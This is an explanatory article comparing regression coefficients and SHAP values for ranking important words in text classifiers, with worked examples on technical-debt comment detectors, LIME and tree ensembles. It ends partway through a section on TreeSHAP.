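# Shapley-value attributions and regression coefficients for ranking words in text classifiers

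## What are coefficients and Shapley values, and what does a word ranking claim?

A text classifier sorts documents into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Many text classifiers use words as features, the measured properties from which a model computes its output, and people often summarise such a classifier by listing its most important words. They commonly rank the words by regression coefficient or by SHAP value (short for Shapley additive explanation). A regression coefficient is the weight that a linear model gives a word in training. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derived SHAP values from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP values exist for any model that turns features into a number, while coefficients exist only for linear models.

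The running example is a classifier of code comments. Programmers who take a shortcut sometimes admit it in a comment beside the code, which software researchers call self-admitted technical debt. They call it "debt" because the quick solution creates extra work later. *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (Nakamura, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often mark these comments with keywords such as TODO or FIXME. One of the earliest detectors matched comments against 62 recurring phrases. Later detectors learn from labelled comments which words indicate a shortcut.

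### From words to a score

A bag of words represents a document as one number per vocabulary word and ignores word order. In the simplest version, the number is a count. The comment "TODO remove this hack" becomes a 1 each for "todo", "remove" and "hack", and a 0 for each of the thousands of vocabulary words it lacks (most pipelines discard words like "this" beforehand). This representation loses context, so "hack" gets the same entry in "an ugly hack" and in "no longer a hack".

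TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word's count more weight if few documents contain the word. A common version multiplies the word's share of the document by log(1/p), where p is the word's document frequency, the share of documents that contain it. In a small example from the course slides *Text Classification* (2026), every word occurs in two of three documents, so the multiplier is log(3/2), about 0.41, and a word that makes up two thirds of a document gets the value 0.27. The multipliers vary much more in larger collections, where a word in half of all documents gets 0.7 and a word in one document out of a hundred gets 4.6.

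Logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability P that the comment admits a shortcut. It adds up word contributions on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$$

Here x is a word's value in the document, b is a constant, and the coefficient β is the change in log-odds per unit of x. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. Suppose b is −3 and the coefficients on word counts are 2.5 for "hack", 2 for "todo" and 0.5 for "remove". The example comment then has log-odds of −3 + 2.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 2, a probability of 88%. Without "hack", its log-odds are −0.5, a probability of 38%. Deleting "hack" lowers the log-odds by 2.5 whatever else the comment contains, which makes the coefficient easy to read.

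With thousands of words and few positive examples, plain training would fit chance patterns in the data, so practitioners add a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The L1 penalty, also known as the Lasso, is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. It pushes small and large coefficients toward zero with equal force, so a word that improves the fit too little gets a coefficient of exactly zero. The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares. Its push weakens as a coefficient shrinks, so coefficients rarely reach zero. The two penalties also treat correlated words differently. If two words always occur together with equal counts and their coefficients should add up to 2, the L1 penalty is the same for coefficients of 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1. The sum of squares is 4 for the first split and 2 for the second, so the L2 penalty favors spreading the weight evenly.

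Rantala, Mäntylä and Lo (2020) produced a typical coefficient ranking in *Prevalence, Contents and Automatic Detection of KL-SATD*. They trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on TF-IDF values from 507,254 comments in 33 Java projects. The model had to pick out the 13,588 comments that contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX, with the keyword hidden. Given one comment of each kind, it scored the keyword comment higher about 88% of the time. "Visit", "consider", "detailed", "perhaps" and "refactor" had the most positive coefficients, and "certain", "determined" and "concrete" had the most negative. Most of these words are what one would expect if programmers were admitting to shortcuts. But "visit" ranks first, and the ranking doesn't show whether the word is related to shortcuts or only reflects how these 33 projects name their functions.

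Tree classifiers have no coefficients. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to word values, such as whether "todo" occurs, and ends in a score. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the documents. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors. In a tree, the effect of "remove" can depend on whether "todo" also occurs, so no single number gives its effect in every comment. The Shapley value is a way to average over this dependence.

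### The Shapley value, worked by hand

Let three words play for points. "Hack" alone earns 4, "todo" alone 2, and "remove" alone 0. "Hack" and "todo" together earn 5, because they partly repeat each other. "Todo" and "remove" earn 3, because "remove" means more after "todo". "Hack" and "remove" earn 4, all three earn 6, and no words earn nothing. The Shapley value of a word is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the words can join:

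| Order of joining | "hack" adds | "todo" adds | "remove" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| hack, todo, remove | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| hack, remove, todo | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| todo, hack, remove | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| todo, remove, hack | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| remove, hack, todo | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| remove, todo, hack | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

"Hack" gives up half a point for its overlap with "todo". "Remove", worthless alone, gets half of the point that it and "todo" create together. For n players and a payoff v(S) for every group S, the general formula is

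$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all players. The bracket is what player i adds to the group S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For "remove" the four groups carry weights of 1/3 (nobody there yet), 1/6 ("hack" there), 1/6 ("todo" there) and 1/3 (both there). The contributions are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which again gives one half.

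This is the only rule that satisfies four properties, or axioms, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) states roughly as follows. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole payoff, here 3.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 6. Symmetry requires two players who add the same amount to every group to get the same share. The dummy axiom requires a player who adds nothing to any group to get zero ("remove" does not qualify, since it adds a point whenever "todo" is there). Additivity requires that when the payoffs of two games are summed, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. Additivity is convenient for a random forest because one can compute the shares tree by tree and average them.

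### A model is not yet a game

The example above assumed all eight payoffs. A trained classifier supplies only one of them, the score of the complete comment. It has no score for a comment in which "todo" is known and "hack" is unknown, because every entry in the bag must hold a number. Entering 0 for "hack" would mean that the word is absent, not that it is unknown. Because absence is also information, the players in a real text game include every word in the vocabulary, even those that are not in the comment.

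A value function defines the model's prediction when only some features are known. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the prediction with no features known is the average prediction, and the SHAP values of a document's features add up to the document's score minus that average. In practice, the average comes from background data, the documents from which the method fills in features it treats as unknown.

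There are two main ways to fill in the unknown features. Interventional SHAP draws them independently of the known ones, so that $v(S)=E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ contains the document's own values and $X_{\bar S}$ contains the drawn ones. The resulting inputs can combine words that no programmer would write together.

Observational SHAP draws the unknown features from their conditional distribution given the known ones, so $v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Learning that a comment contains "todo" then changes the expected prediction partly because it makes the words that often accompany "todo" more likely.

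Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the observational version, then assumed independence to make it computable, which is how popular tools such as KernelSHAP came to use the interventional version. For a linear model, the interventional version reduces to the word's coefficient times the difference between the word's value and its average. Researchers still dispute which version suits correlated words. The axioms do not settle the dispute, because they only determine how to divide the payoff of a given game. Each value function defines a different game with its own unique answer, so Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*,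 conclude that the much-cited uniqueness result gives no reason to prefer one value function over another.

### From one document to a ranking

A SHAP value is local, meaning that it applies to one word in one document. "Hack" may get +3 in a comment that contains it and a slightly negative value in a comment that does not. A coefficient is global because it is the same for all documents, but multiplying it by the feature's value in a document gives a local counterpart. Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, used coefficients to rank the letter sequences that a linear classifier used to recognise medieval Latin authors, and used these products to explain individual authorship attributions.

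The usual way to turn local SHAP values into a global ranking is to average their absolute values over a set of documents, which gives the mean absolute SHAP. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, but it also discards the direction, so the score alone does not show whether a word is evidence for or against a shortcut. Averaging also hides how a word's effect is spread across documents. A word with a SHAP value of 3 in one comment out of a hundred and 0 in the rest scores 0.03, the same as a word that shifts the output by 0.03 in every comment.

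*Data Balancing Improves Self-Admitted Technical Debt Detection* (Sridharan, Mantyla and colleagues, 2021) applies this score to comment classifiers, with words as the players. Its logistic regression for the Java project JMeter had 2,991 words, of which 875 had any nonzero SHAP value. A game with 2,991 players has 2 to the power of 2,991 groups, which is too many to evaluate individually, so practical methods either sample groups or exploit the structure of the model.

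### Four readings of "top words"

People use lists of top words for different purposes, and a word that should rank first for one purpose may not belong on the list for another.

On the most modest reading, a word ranking shows which words move the model's score and by how much. Mean absolute SHAP measures this without using the true labels, as Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. If the comment classifier were trained on randomly shuffled labels, SHAP would still rank the words that move its score, even though the score would be useless. Coefficients have a similar limitation. Labels shape them during training, but a large coefficient does not show that the word makes predictions more accurate.

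Someone who wants to shorten the vocabulary needs to know which words the model requires for its accuracy. Measuring this requires labels and a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, review several such measures. Permutation importance shuffles one word's values among the documents and records how much the loss of the unchanged model rises. Leave-one-covariate-out trains a new model without the word and compares the losses. SAGE, a Shapley version, uses the reduction in loss as the payoff. These measures can give very different results. If "todo" and "fixme" nearly always occur together and the model relies on "todo", shuffling "todo" raises the loss, while retraining without it changes the loss very little because the new model uses "fixme" instead. So a word that one fitted model needs may be unnecessary when the same procedure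 trains a new model without it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the general pattern that models with nearly the same accuracy often rely on different features.

A linguist or software researcher may care little about the model and want to know which words are associated with the label in the data. Ewald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of association. A word has an unconditional association if it helps predict the label on its own, and a conditional one if it helps once the other words are known. Neither implies the other. A noisy copy of a perfect predictor has only the unconditional kind. The reverse happens if two words occur independently, each in half of the documents, and the label is positive when exactly one of them is present. Neither word helps predict the label on its own, but together they predict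 it perfectly. An L1-penalised model may give the noisy copy a coefficient of zero, so a reader who treats the coefficients as a list of associations would miss its unconditional association.

On the most ambitious reading, a word ranking shows which words would still predict the label in projects outside the training data. Predictions can be expected to get somewhat worse on such projects. *Multi-Artifact Analysis of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026), a study of 23 open-source projects, found that models trained on ordinary technical debt often miss the kind peculiar to scientific code. Sridharan and colleagues tested their classifiers on ten Java projects, both within a project and on a project left out of training. For the project EMF, their chosen model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at best 1) was 0.696 after training on EMF's own comments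 and 0.522 after training on the other nine projects. For Apache Ant, the score was higher after training on the other projects (0.554, compared with 0.476), perhaps because Ant has only 123 admitted shortcuts to learn from.

In the same data, a word could do well on the other readings and fail on transfer. In ArgoUML, one of the ten projects, developers admit a shortcut in 24% of the comments, compared with about 7% in the other nine projects combined. A class name that occurs only in ArgoUML would therefore be associated with the label in the pooled data, even if it had nothing to do with shortcuts. A classifier trained on the pooled data could give the name a large coefficient and gain some accuracy from it, but the name would not help in an eleventh project, where it would never occur.

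## How does SHAP rank words in a linear classifier?

In a linear classifier, a word contributes the same amount whichever other words it is added to, so its Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the word's value in the document and its average value. Mean absolute SHAP therefore multiplies the size of each coefficient by how much the word's value varies across documents, which ranks rare words lower than coefficient size alone would.

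### One word in one document

Write the classifier's score (the log-odds in logistic regression) as $f(x)=b+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$. For a group S of known words, interventional SHAP averages this score over the background values of all the other words. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the group's payoff is

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\mu_j$$

where μ is a word's mean in the background data. When word i joins the group, its term changes from βμ to βx and every other term stays the same:

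$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on S. The word adds the same amount in every order of joining, and that amount is its SHAP value:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

Lundberg and Lee state this formula for independent features and credit it to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it under the same assumption. As Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the formula also holds for correlated words in the interventional version, because that version draws the unknown words independently of the known ones. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives an extreme example, a model that adds two features that are both 1 in half of the cases and both 0 in the rest. The calculation mixes a 1 with a 0, a combination that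 never occurs in the data, but the first feature's SHAP value is still its value minus one half.

Take the comment "TODO remove this hack" again, with coefficients of 2.5 for "hack", 2 for "todo" and 0.5 for "remove", and a constant of −3. Suppose that "hack" occurs in 2% of the background comments, "todo" in 10% and "remove" in 4%. The SHAP values are then 2.45, 1.8 and 0.48. The average log-odds are −2.73, and adding the three values gives the comment's own log-odds of 2. The starting point is −2.73 and not the constant −3, because the average comment contains a little of each word. (Lundberg and Lee's printed formula starts from the constant, which is right only if every feature has a mean of zero.)

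### From SHAP values to a ranking

In symbols, as *φ-Table* (2025) writes it, mean absolute SHAP is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_{ij}|$$

for word j and m documents. In a linear model the coefficient is the same in every document, so it comes out of the sum. What remains is the average distance between the word's value and its mean, known as the mean absolute deviation:

$$I_j=|\beta_j|\cdot\operatorname{mean}|x_j-\mu_j|$$

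If x only records whether a word is present, its mean is the document frequency p. A share p of the documents contain the word and lie 1 − p above the mean. The other documents, a share of 1 − p, lie p below it. The mean absolute deviation is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, and the ranking score is

$$I_j=2p_j(1-p_j)\,|\beta_j|$$

The frequency factor peaks at 0.5, for a word that appears in half of the documents. For a rare word, which appears in a small fraction p of the documents, the factor is close to 2p. If one rare word appears half as often as another, its coefficient must therefore be about twice as large for the two to rank equally.

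Three words with invented frequencies and coefficients show how much this matters. A project name occurs in 1% of the comments and has a coefficient of 3. "Todo" occurs in 10% and has a coefficient of 2. "During" occurs in half of the comments and has a coefficient of 0.3.

| Score | Formula for positive β | Project name | "todo" | "during" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | β | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
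| Mean absolute SHAP | 2p(1 − p)β | 0.059 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Coefficient × standard deviation | √(p(1 − p)) β | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Mean absolute SHAP where the word occurs | (1 − p)β | 2.97 | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| Highest minus lowest SHAP value | β | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |

The coefficients rank the project name first, but mean absolute SHAP ranks it last, behind a word that barely affects any prediction. To have the same mean absolute SHAP as "todo", the name would need a coefficient of about 18, which would multiply the odds by more than 60 million. The factor 2p(1 − p) depends only on a word's frequency, so "kludge", a real sign of a shortcut, would fall just as far if it had the same coefficient and frequency as the project name. Project names may therefore drop down a SHAP list only because they are rare.

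The standard deviation gives a third order, with the project name in the middle. This score is the root mean square of the SHAP values, which *CIMLA* (2023), a method for inferring causal networks, uses instead of the mean absolute value. Squaring gives more weight to the few documents in which a rare word has a large effect. The choice would not matter for bell-shaped features, because their mean absolute deviation is always about 80% of their standard deviation. For a present-or-absent word the ratio is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 for "during" but 0.2 for the project name. Standardising the words before training (subtracting each word's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) gives the third row directly as the new model's coefficients, provided that training involves no penalty.

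Averaging only over the documents that contain each word restores the coefficient order here, as it does whenever the words are rare enough for 1 − p to be close to 1. A very common word can still rank below a word with a smaller coefficient. For example, a word with a coefficient of 1 and a frequency of 50% scores 0.5, while a word with a coefficient of 0.6 and a frequency of 1% scores 0.594.

The Shapley axioms determine the value of one word in one document but give no rule for combining values across documents, so they do not single out mean absolute SHAP as the right summary. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), which introduced SAGE, describes the averaging as a heuristic use of a local method. *beeswarm plot*, a page in the SHAP software library's documentation, warns that the plot's default order emphasises "broad average impact" over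 rare but large effects, and offers sorting by the largest absolute value instead.

For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used the default mean-absolute rankings somewhere in their work. Some complained that the average misses rare features that have a large influence when present. One alternative Okeson and colleagues propose is the range, the highest SHAP value minus the lowest. For present-or-absent words in a linear model, the range is β(1 − p) − (−βp) = β, so ranking by range is the same as ranking by coefficient. In a second study, seven developers compared rankings by several statistics. They became less sure that they understood the model, because they saw more of its quirks, and they worried about the time the comparison would take.

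### Credit for words that are absent

Exactly half of a word's mean absolute SHAP value comes from documents that lack the word. For "todo", the 10% of comments that contain it contribute 1.8 each and the 90% that don't contribute 0.2 each, so each group adds 0.18 to the mean. The two halves are equal because SHAP measures deviations from the mean, and deviations above a mean always balance those below it.

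The SHAP library's tutorial *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* explains a classifier that uses TF-IDF values and an L2 penalty. It was trained on 20,000 film reviews and labels 85% of another 5,000 correctly. The first review explained is an enthusiastic one of *Twelve Monkeys*, and one of the features that count is "bad", a word the review doesn't contain. "Bad" is evidence for a negative review, so its coefficient is negative. Its value here is zero, which is below its average, so x − μ is negative too, and the product favors a positive label. The tutorial notes that missing words are often just as important as those in the text. Counting them is reasonable for explaining why the score differs from the average review's score, but it will seem odd to a reader who wants to know which words in the review made it positive.

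By the same arithmetic, one word can push towards different classes in different documents. "During" gets +0.15 in a comment that contains it and −0.15 in one that does not. With TF-IDF values, even a word that is present can have a SHAP value with the opposite sign to its coefficient. Suppose "great" has a coefficient of 4 and an average value of 0.02. In a long review that mentions it once, its value might be 0.015, and its SHAP value is then −0.02, slight evidence for a negative review. Mean absolute SHAP discards direction, but the sign of a linear model's coefficient supplies it, because a larger value of the word always raises the score if the coefficient is positive. A SHAP list for a linear classifier is therefore easier to read with that sign beside each word. The tutorial first states that higher SHAP values make a negative review more likely, and then that the features pushing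 upwards raise the chance of a positive one. The second statement is correct, because the tutorial's code labels positive reviews as true.

Measuring from an empty document instead of the average one gives absent words no credit. The SHAP value is then βx, and the three words score 0.03, 0.20 and 0.15. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares such an all-zeros baseline with a mean baseline and finds the mean arguably reasonable for linear models. With a mean baseline, the result does not depend on how the analyst codes a feature. If a 1 stood for "todo is absent", an all-zeros baseline would move all the credit to comments without the word, while the credit under a mean baseline would stay the same. But the mean of a yes-or-no feature describes no real case, since no comment contains a tenth of a "todo". This is harmless in a linear model, where scoring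 the average document gives the same number as averaging the scores of real documents.

The two baselines differ most for words that nearly every document contains. With the average comment as the baseline, a word present in all comments has a mean absolute SHAP of zero whatever its coefficient, because it doesn't contribute to differences between the comments' scores. With an empty document as the baseline, its mean absolute SHAP equals the absolute value of its coefficient.

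These differences explain why two descriptions of coefficients seem to conflict. The SHAP library's documentation warns that an option that simply returns the coefficients "does not approximate SHAP values in a meaningful way", while Chen and colleagues call the coefficient vector "an interventional style explanation". The warning is fair for a single document, since the coefficient ignores the word's value there and often has the opposite sign to the SHAP value. But the second description also holds, because both numbers measure how the same fitted model's output changes when one word changes and the others do not.

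### Scaling, document length and the penalty

A coefficient is the change in score per unit of a feature, so it depends on the unit. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) measures importance with a related Shapley score, the squared coefficient times the variance, and notes that multiplying a feature by c divides its coefficient by c but leaves its importance unchanged. Mean absolute SHAP is also unaffected by this rescaling, but a ranking by coefficients can change.

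TF-IDF rescales each word's feature by a different factor. Suppose a present word gets the value log(1/p) instead of 1, which is 4.6 for the project name, 2.3 for "todo" and 0.69 for "during". A classifier that makes the same predictions as before then has coefficients of 0.65, 0.87 and 0.43, so "todo" now ranks above the project name. SHAP has a real advantage over raw coefficients here, because the mean absolute SHAP scores are still 0.059, 0.36 and 0.15.

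Most TF-IDF software also divides a document's values by the square root of the sum of their squares. In a comment of three equally weighted words, each word has a value of 0.58, and in a comment of fifty such words, 0.14. The same word therefore has about four times the effect on the score in the short comment. For a word whose value is above its mean wherever it occurs, mean absolute SHAP becomes 2p(1 − p)|β| times the average value where it occurs, which favors words from short documents. This normalisation also makes each word's value depend on the other words in the comment. Deleting one of the three words raises the other two from 0.58 to 0.71, but SHAP changes one value and holds the rest fixed, which produces a set of values that no actual comment could have. A word's SHAP value therefore no longer equals the effect of editing the comment.

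The penalty makes scaling matter for SHAP too, because it changes the model itself. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive how much the L1 and L2 penalties shrink the coefficients of present-or-absent features in ordinary linear regression. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features and no noise, an L2 penalty of strength λ on n documents gives

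$$\hat\beta=\beta\,\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{n\,p(1-p)+\lambda}$$

where β is the true coefficient. With 1,000 comments and λ = 10, the project name keeps half of its coefficient and falls from 3 to 1.49. "Todo" keeps 90% and now leads with 1.80, and "during" keeps 96%. The L2 penalty has demoted the rare word before anyone computes a SHAP value, and mean absolute SHAP then demotes it a second time.

TF-IDF largely undoes the first demotion. It gives rare words larger values, so they need smaller coefficients and are penalised less. With the log(1/p) values above and the same λ, the project name keeps 95% of its effect instead of 50%, and its mean absolute SHAP is 0.057 instead of 0.030. So a change of units leaves SHAP values the same only if the refitted model makes the same predictions, which a penalised model generally does not.

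In Larsson and Wallin's formula for the L1 penalty, a word drops out of the model once λ reaches np(1 − p)|β|, which is n/2 times the mean absolute SHAP that the word would have without a penalty. As λ grows, the project name drops out first (at 29.7), then "during" (at 75), then "todo" (at 180). At least in this idealised setting, an L1 penalty on unscaled words removes them in order of mean absolute SHAP, smallest first. Logistic regression on real text departs from this setting, but Larsson and Wallin report that frequency still affects shrinkage in experiments with correlated and noisy data.

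Scaling the features removes this dependence on frequency. The L2 penalty requires dividing each feature by its standard deviation, and the L1 penalty requires dividing it by its variance. Either scaling makes the estimates for rare features noisier. The choice of scaling can also change which features a list contains. On the w1a dataset, the top five features in an L1-penalised model of standardised features had coefficients of 1.4 to 1.8. When Larsson and Wallin instead divided each feature by its largest absolute value, two of those five had coefficients of zero, and the largest coefficient among the other three was 0.78.

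### Which documents count as background

For a linear model, interventional SHAP uses only each word's mean from the background data. A small sample gives a poor estimate of this mean for rare words. The SHAP library's standard background object keeps at most 100 documents by default, and a project name that occurs in 1% of comments is missing from about 37% of such samples. Its estimated mean is then zero, so documents without the name contribute nothing, and its mean absolute SHAP over the full collection is 0.03 instead of the 0.059 given by the true mean. If three of the 100 comments contain the name, the score is 0.12. Users can raise the limit. According to the SHAP documentation, users of linear models can also pass in the means and covariances directly, and these can be computed from all the documents.

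The choice of documents can affect the ranking far more than their number. Suppose the project name occurs in 40% of the comments of its own project. An analyst who computes SHAP values for the same model on that project alone gets 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.44 for the name. If "todo" and "during" are as frequent there as elsewhere, the name moves from last place to first, although its coefficient is 3 in both cases. A SHAP ranking therefore depends on the documents as well as the model, and readers can't learn much from a published list of top words unless they know which documents were used.

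### Log-odds or probability

The results so far apply to the log-odds. Many people would rather explain the probability, but the simple formula does not hold there because the same change in log-odds can produce different changes in probability. Adding "todo", which has a coefficient of 2, raises a comment's predicted probability from 50% to 88%, but raises it by only 1.6 points if it starts at 98.2%. The SHAP value of "todo" on the probability scale therefore depends on the other words in the comment.

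The ranking can also change on the probability scale. If the three-word example has a constant of −4 and the words occur independently, the average comment has a 3.6% chance of admitting a shortcut. Mean absolute SHAP on this scale is 0.021 for "todo", 0.006 for the project name and 0.005 for "during". "During" ranked well above the project name on the log-odds scale, but it ranks below it here because adding 0.3 to the log-odds hardly changes a probability near 2%, whereas adding 3 raises it to about 27%.

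Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that even the sign of a SHAP value can differ between the log-odds and probability scales. They analyse a logistic model with a positive constant and two independent features with bell-shaped distributions. When both features are at their means, their SHAP values are zero for the log-odds but positive for the probability. Learning that a feature is at its mean doesn't change the expected log-odds, but it removes some uncertainty about them. When the average log-odds are positive, this raises the expected probability, because the probability curve flattens towards 100% and uncertainty therefore lowers the average. Kumar and Chandran also find cases in which the most important feature differs between the two scales. SHAP values for the final yes-or-no decision jump at the decision threshold, so two nearly identical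 documents can get very different explanations.

### LIME on the same classifier

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the best-known alternative to SHAP for explaining single predictions. For text, it makes several thousand copies of a document with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model that predicts these outputs from which words remain, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This model's coefficients are the explanation.

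Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what this procedure returns when the original model is itself linear in length-normalised TF-IDF values. For a document with many words, none of them dominant, the answer is approximately

$$1.36\cdot\beta_j\cdot x_j$$

The constant is above 1 because normalisation increases the values of the remaining words when LIME deletes others. It is roughly the same for every word and does not affect their order. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the result for equally weighted copies, but it also closely matched 100 runs of LIME with the default weights.

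Apart from the constant, this is the SHAP value measured from an empty document. LIME only deletes words that are in the text, so "bad" gets no credit for its absence from the *Twelve Monkeys* review. LIME and ordinary SHAP order the rare words in a text almost identically, because a rare word's mean is close to zero, which makes β(x − μ) close to βx. They order common words differently, because a word that has its typical value in a document gets a SHAP value near zero but full credit under LIME.

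The approximation holds for a linear score, but LIME normally explains a class probability, which for logistic regression is a nonlinear function of that score. LIME's output also depends on a setting that controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as more words are removed. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose this setting. In one of their experiments, the word "came" counted against the predicted class at one value of the setting and in favor of it at another.

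## How does SHAP rank words in a tree classifier?

A tree classifier has no coefficients to rescale, so SHAP software has to work out each word's value document by document before averaging the absolute values. The resulting ranking also counts effects that depend on combinations of words, which a linear model of single words cannot represent. (If every tree has only one split, on whether a single word occurs, there are no such combinations. The ensemble is then a linear model, and the formula 2p(1 − p)|β| still holds.)

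### Split counts, gain and permutation

Before SHAP, the usual ranking scores for tree ensembles were split count, gain and permutation importance. Split count is the number of times the trees split on a word, regardless of whether a split separates ten documents or thousands. Gain is the total reduction in training loss from splits on the word. Permutation importance is the increase in loss from shuffling the word's values.

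Lundberg and Lee (2017) demonstrate a less obvious fault of gain with two small trees in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*. Both trees predict a patient's score from two symptoms, fever and cough. In tree A, the score is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Tree B adds 10 points for a cough, so cough matters more in B. A quarter of the patients have each of the four combinations of symptoms, and both trees predict every score correctly.

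| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for neither, fever only, cough only, both | 0, 0, 0, 80 | 0, 0, 10, 90 |
| First split | fever | cough |
| Number of splits on cough | 2 | 1 |
| Gain of fever | 400 | 800 |
| Gain of cough | 800 | 625 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of fever | 20 | 20 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of cough | 20 | 25 |

The gain of cough, meaning the drop in mean squared error from splitting on it, falls from 800 in tree A to 625 in tree B, although cough has a larger effect in tree B. In tree A, the error starts at 1,200, the fever split lowers it to 800, and the cough splits remove the remaining 800. In tree B, the error starts at 1,425 and the cough split comes first, lowering it to 800, so fever gets credit for the remaining 800. Most of the predictive value lies in the combination of symptoms, and gain credits it to whichever symptom the tree splits on last.

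SHAP values avoid this because they average over both orders in which the two symptoms can be added. For a patient with both symptoms, cough gets 30 in tree A and 35 in tree B, while fever gets 30 in both. Lundberg and Lee call this property consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features, its SHAP value cannot fall. This guarantee applies to the signed value for one case and does not automatically extend to an average of absolute values.

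The example also depends on which version of gain the software reports. According to a tutorial for the explanation library ELI5, ELI5 defaults to the average gain per split, not the total, for the boosting library XGBoost. By that measure cough rises from 400 to 625, because one of tree A's two splits on cough separates patients who score 0 either way. Without that split, the average would again fall, from 800 to 625.

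In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) compared the measures on text. They trained a boosted ensemble of 50 trees to predict sentiment from 11,712 tweets about airlines, with 1,686 words as features. For each of 2,928 other tweets, they took the feature that a method rated most negative and replaced its value with the value from a random tweet. Replacing the features chosen by SHAP raised the predicted sentiment most. Gain and permutation selected "thank", whose absence lowers a tweet's predicted sentiment, while split count selected "to". The comparison favors SHAP somewhat, since the older measures give one word for all tweets and SHAP can give a different word for each. Still, "to" is a poor choice for a sentiment classifier, and probably came first because such a common word gives deep trees many chances to split.

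Gain measures how much a word helped the trees fit the training labels, while SHAP measures how much the word changes their output, so SHAP is not simply a corrected version of gain.

### "Not good", worked by hand

Suppose a tree gives a review +1 if it contains "good" without "not", −1 if it contains both, and 0 if it lacks "good". The two words occur independently, each in half of the reviews, so the average score is 0.

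Take a review with both words. If only "good" is known, "not" is equally likely to be present or absent, and the expected score is 0. If only "not" is known, the expected score is −0.5, because half of such reviews contain "good". With both known, it is −1. "Good" therefore adds 0 if it joins first and −0.5 if it joins second, which gives it a SHAP value of −0.25. "Not" adds −0.5 or −1, which gives it −0.75. The same calculation for all four kinds of review gives:

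| Words in the review | Score | SHAP of "good" | SHAP of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| "good" only | +1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| "not" only | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| neither | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A linear model fitted to these scores by least squares gives "good" a coefficient of zero, because reviews with and without "good" both average 0. The model's fitted score is 0.5 for a review without "not" and −0.5 for a review with it, and these fitted scores account for half of the variance. Deleting "good" changes the tree's score for every review that contains it, but the coefficients alone would suggest that the word is irrelevant.

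The improvement depends on the tree, since SHAP also gives "good" zero when applied to the linear model. A linear model can match the tree's predictions if it has an extra feature for "good" and "not" occurring together. Its coefficients are 1 for "good", −2 for the pair and 0 for "not", and the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.5, 0.75 and 0 respectively. So "not" ranks first in the tree and last in this linear model, even though the two models agree on every review.

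### How TreeSHAP avoids the sum over groups

The direct way to compute SHAP values for a tree is to calculate the expected score for every group of known words. For each group, the calculation starts at the top of the tree and follows the document's own branch at every split on a known word. At a split on an unknown word, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training documents that went down it. A real vocabulary has far too many groups for this method.

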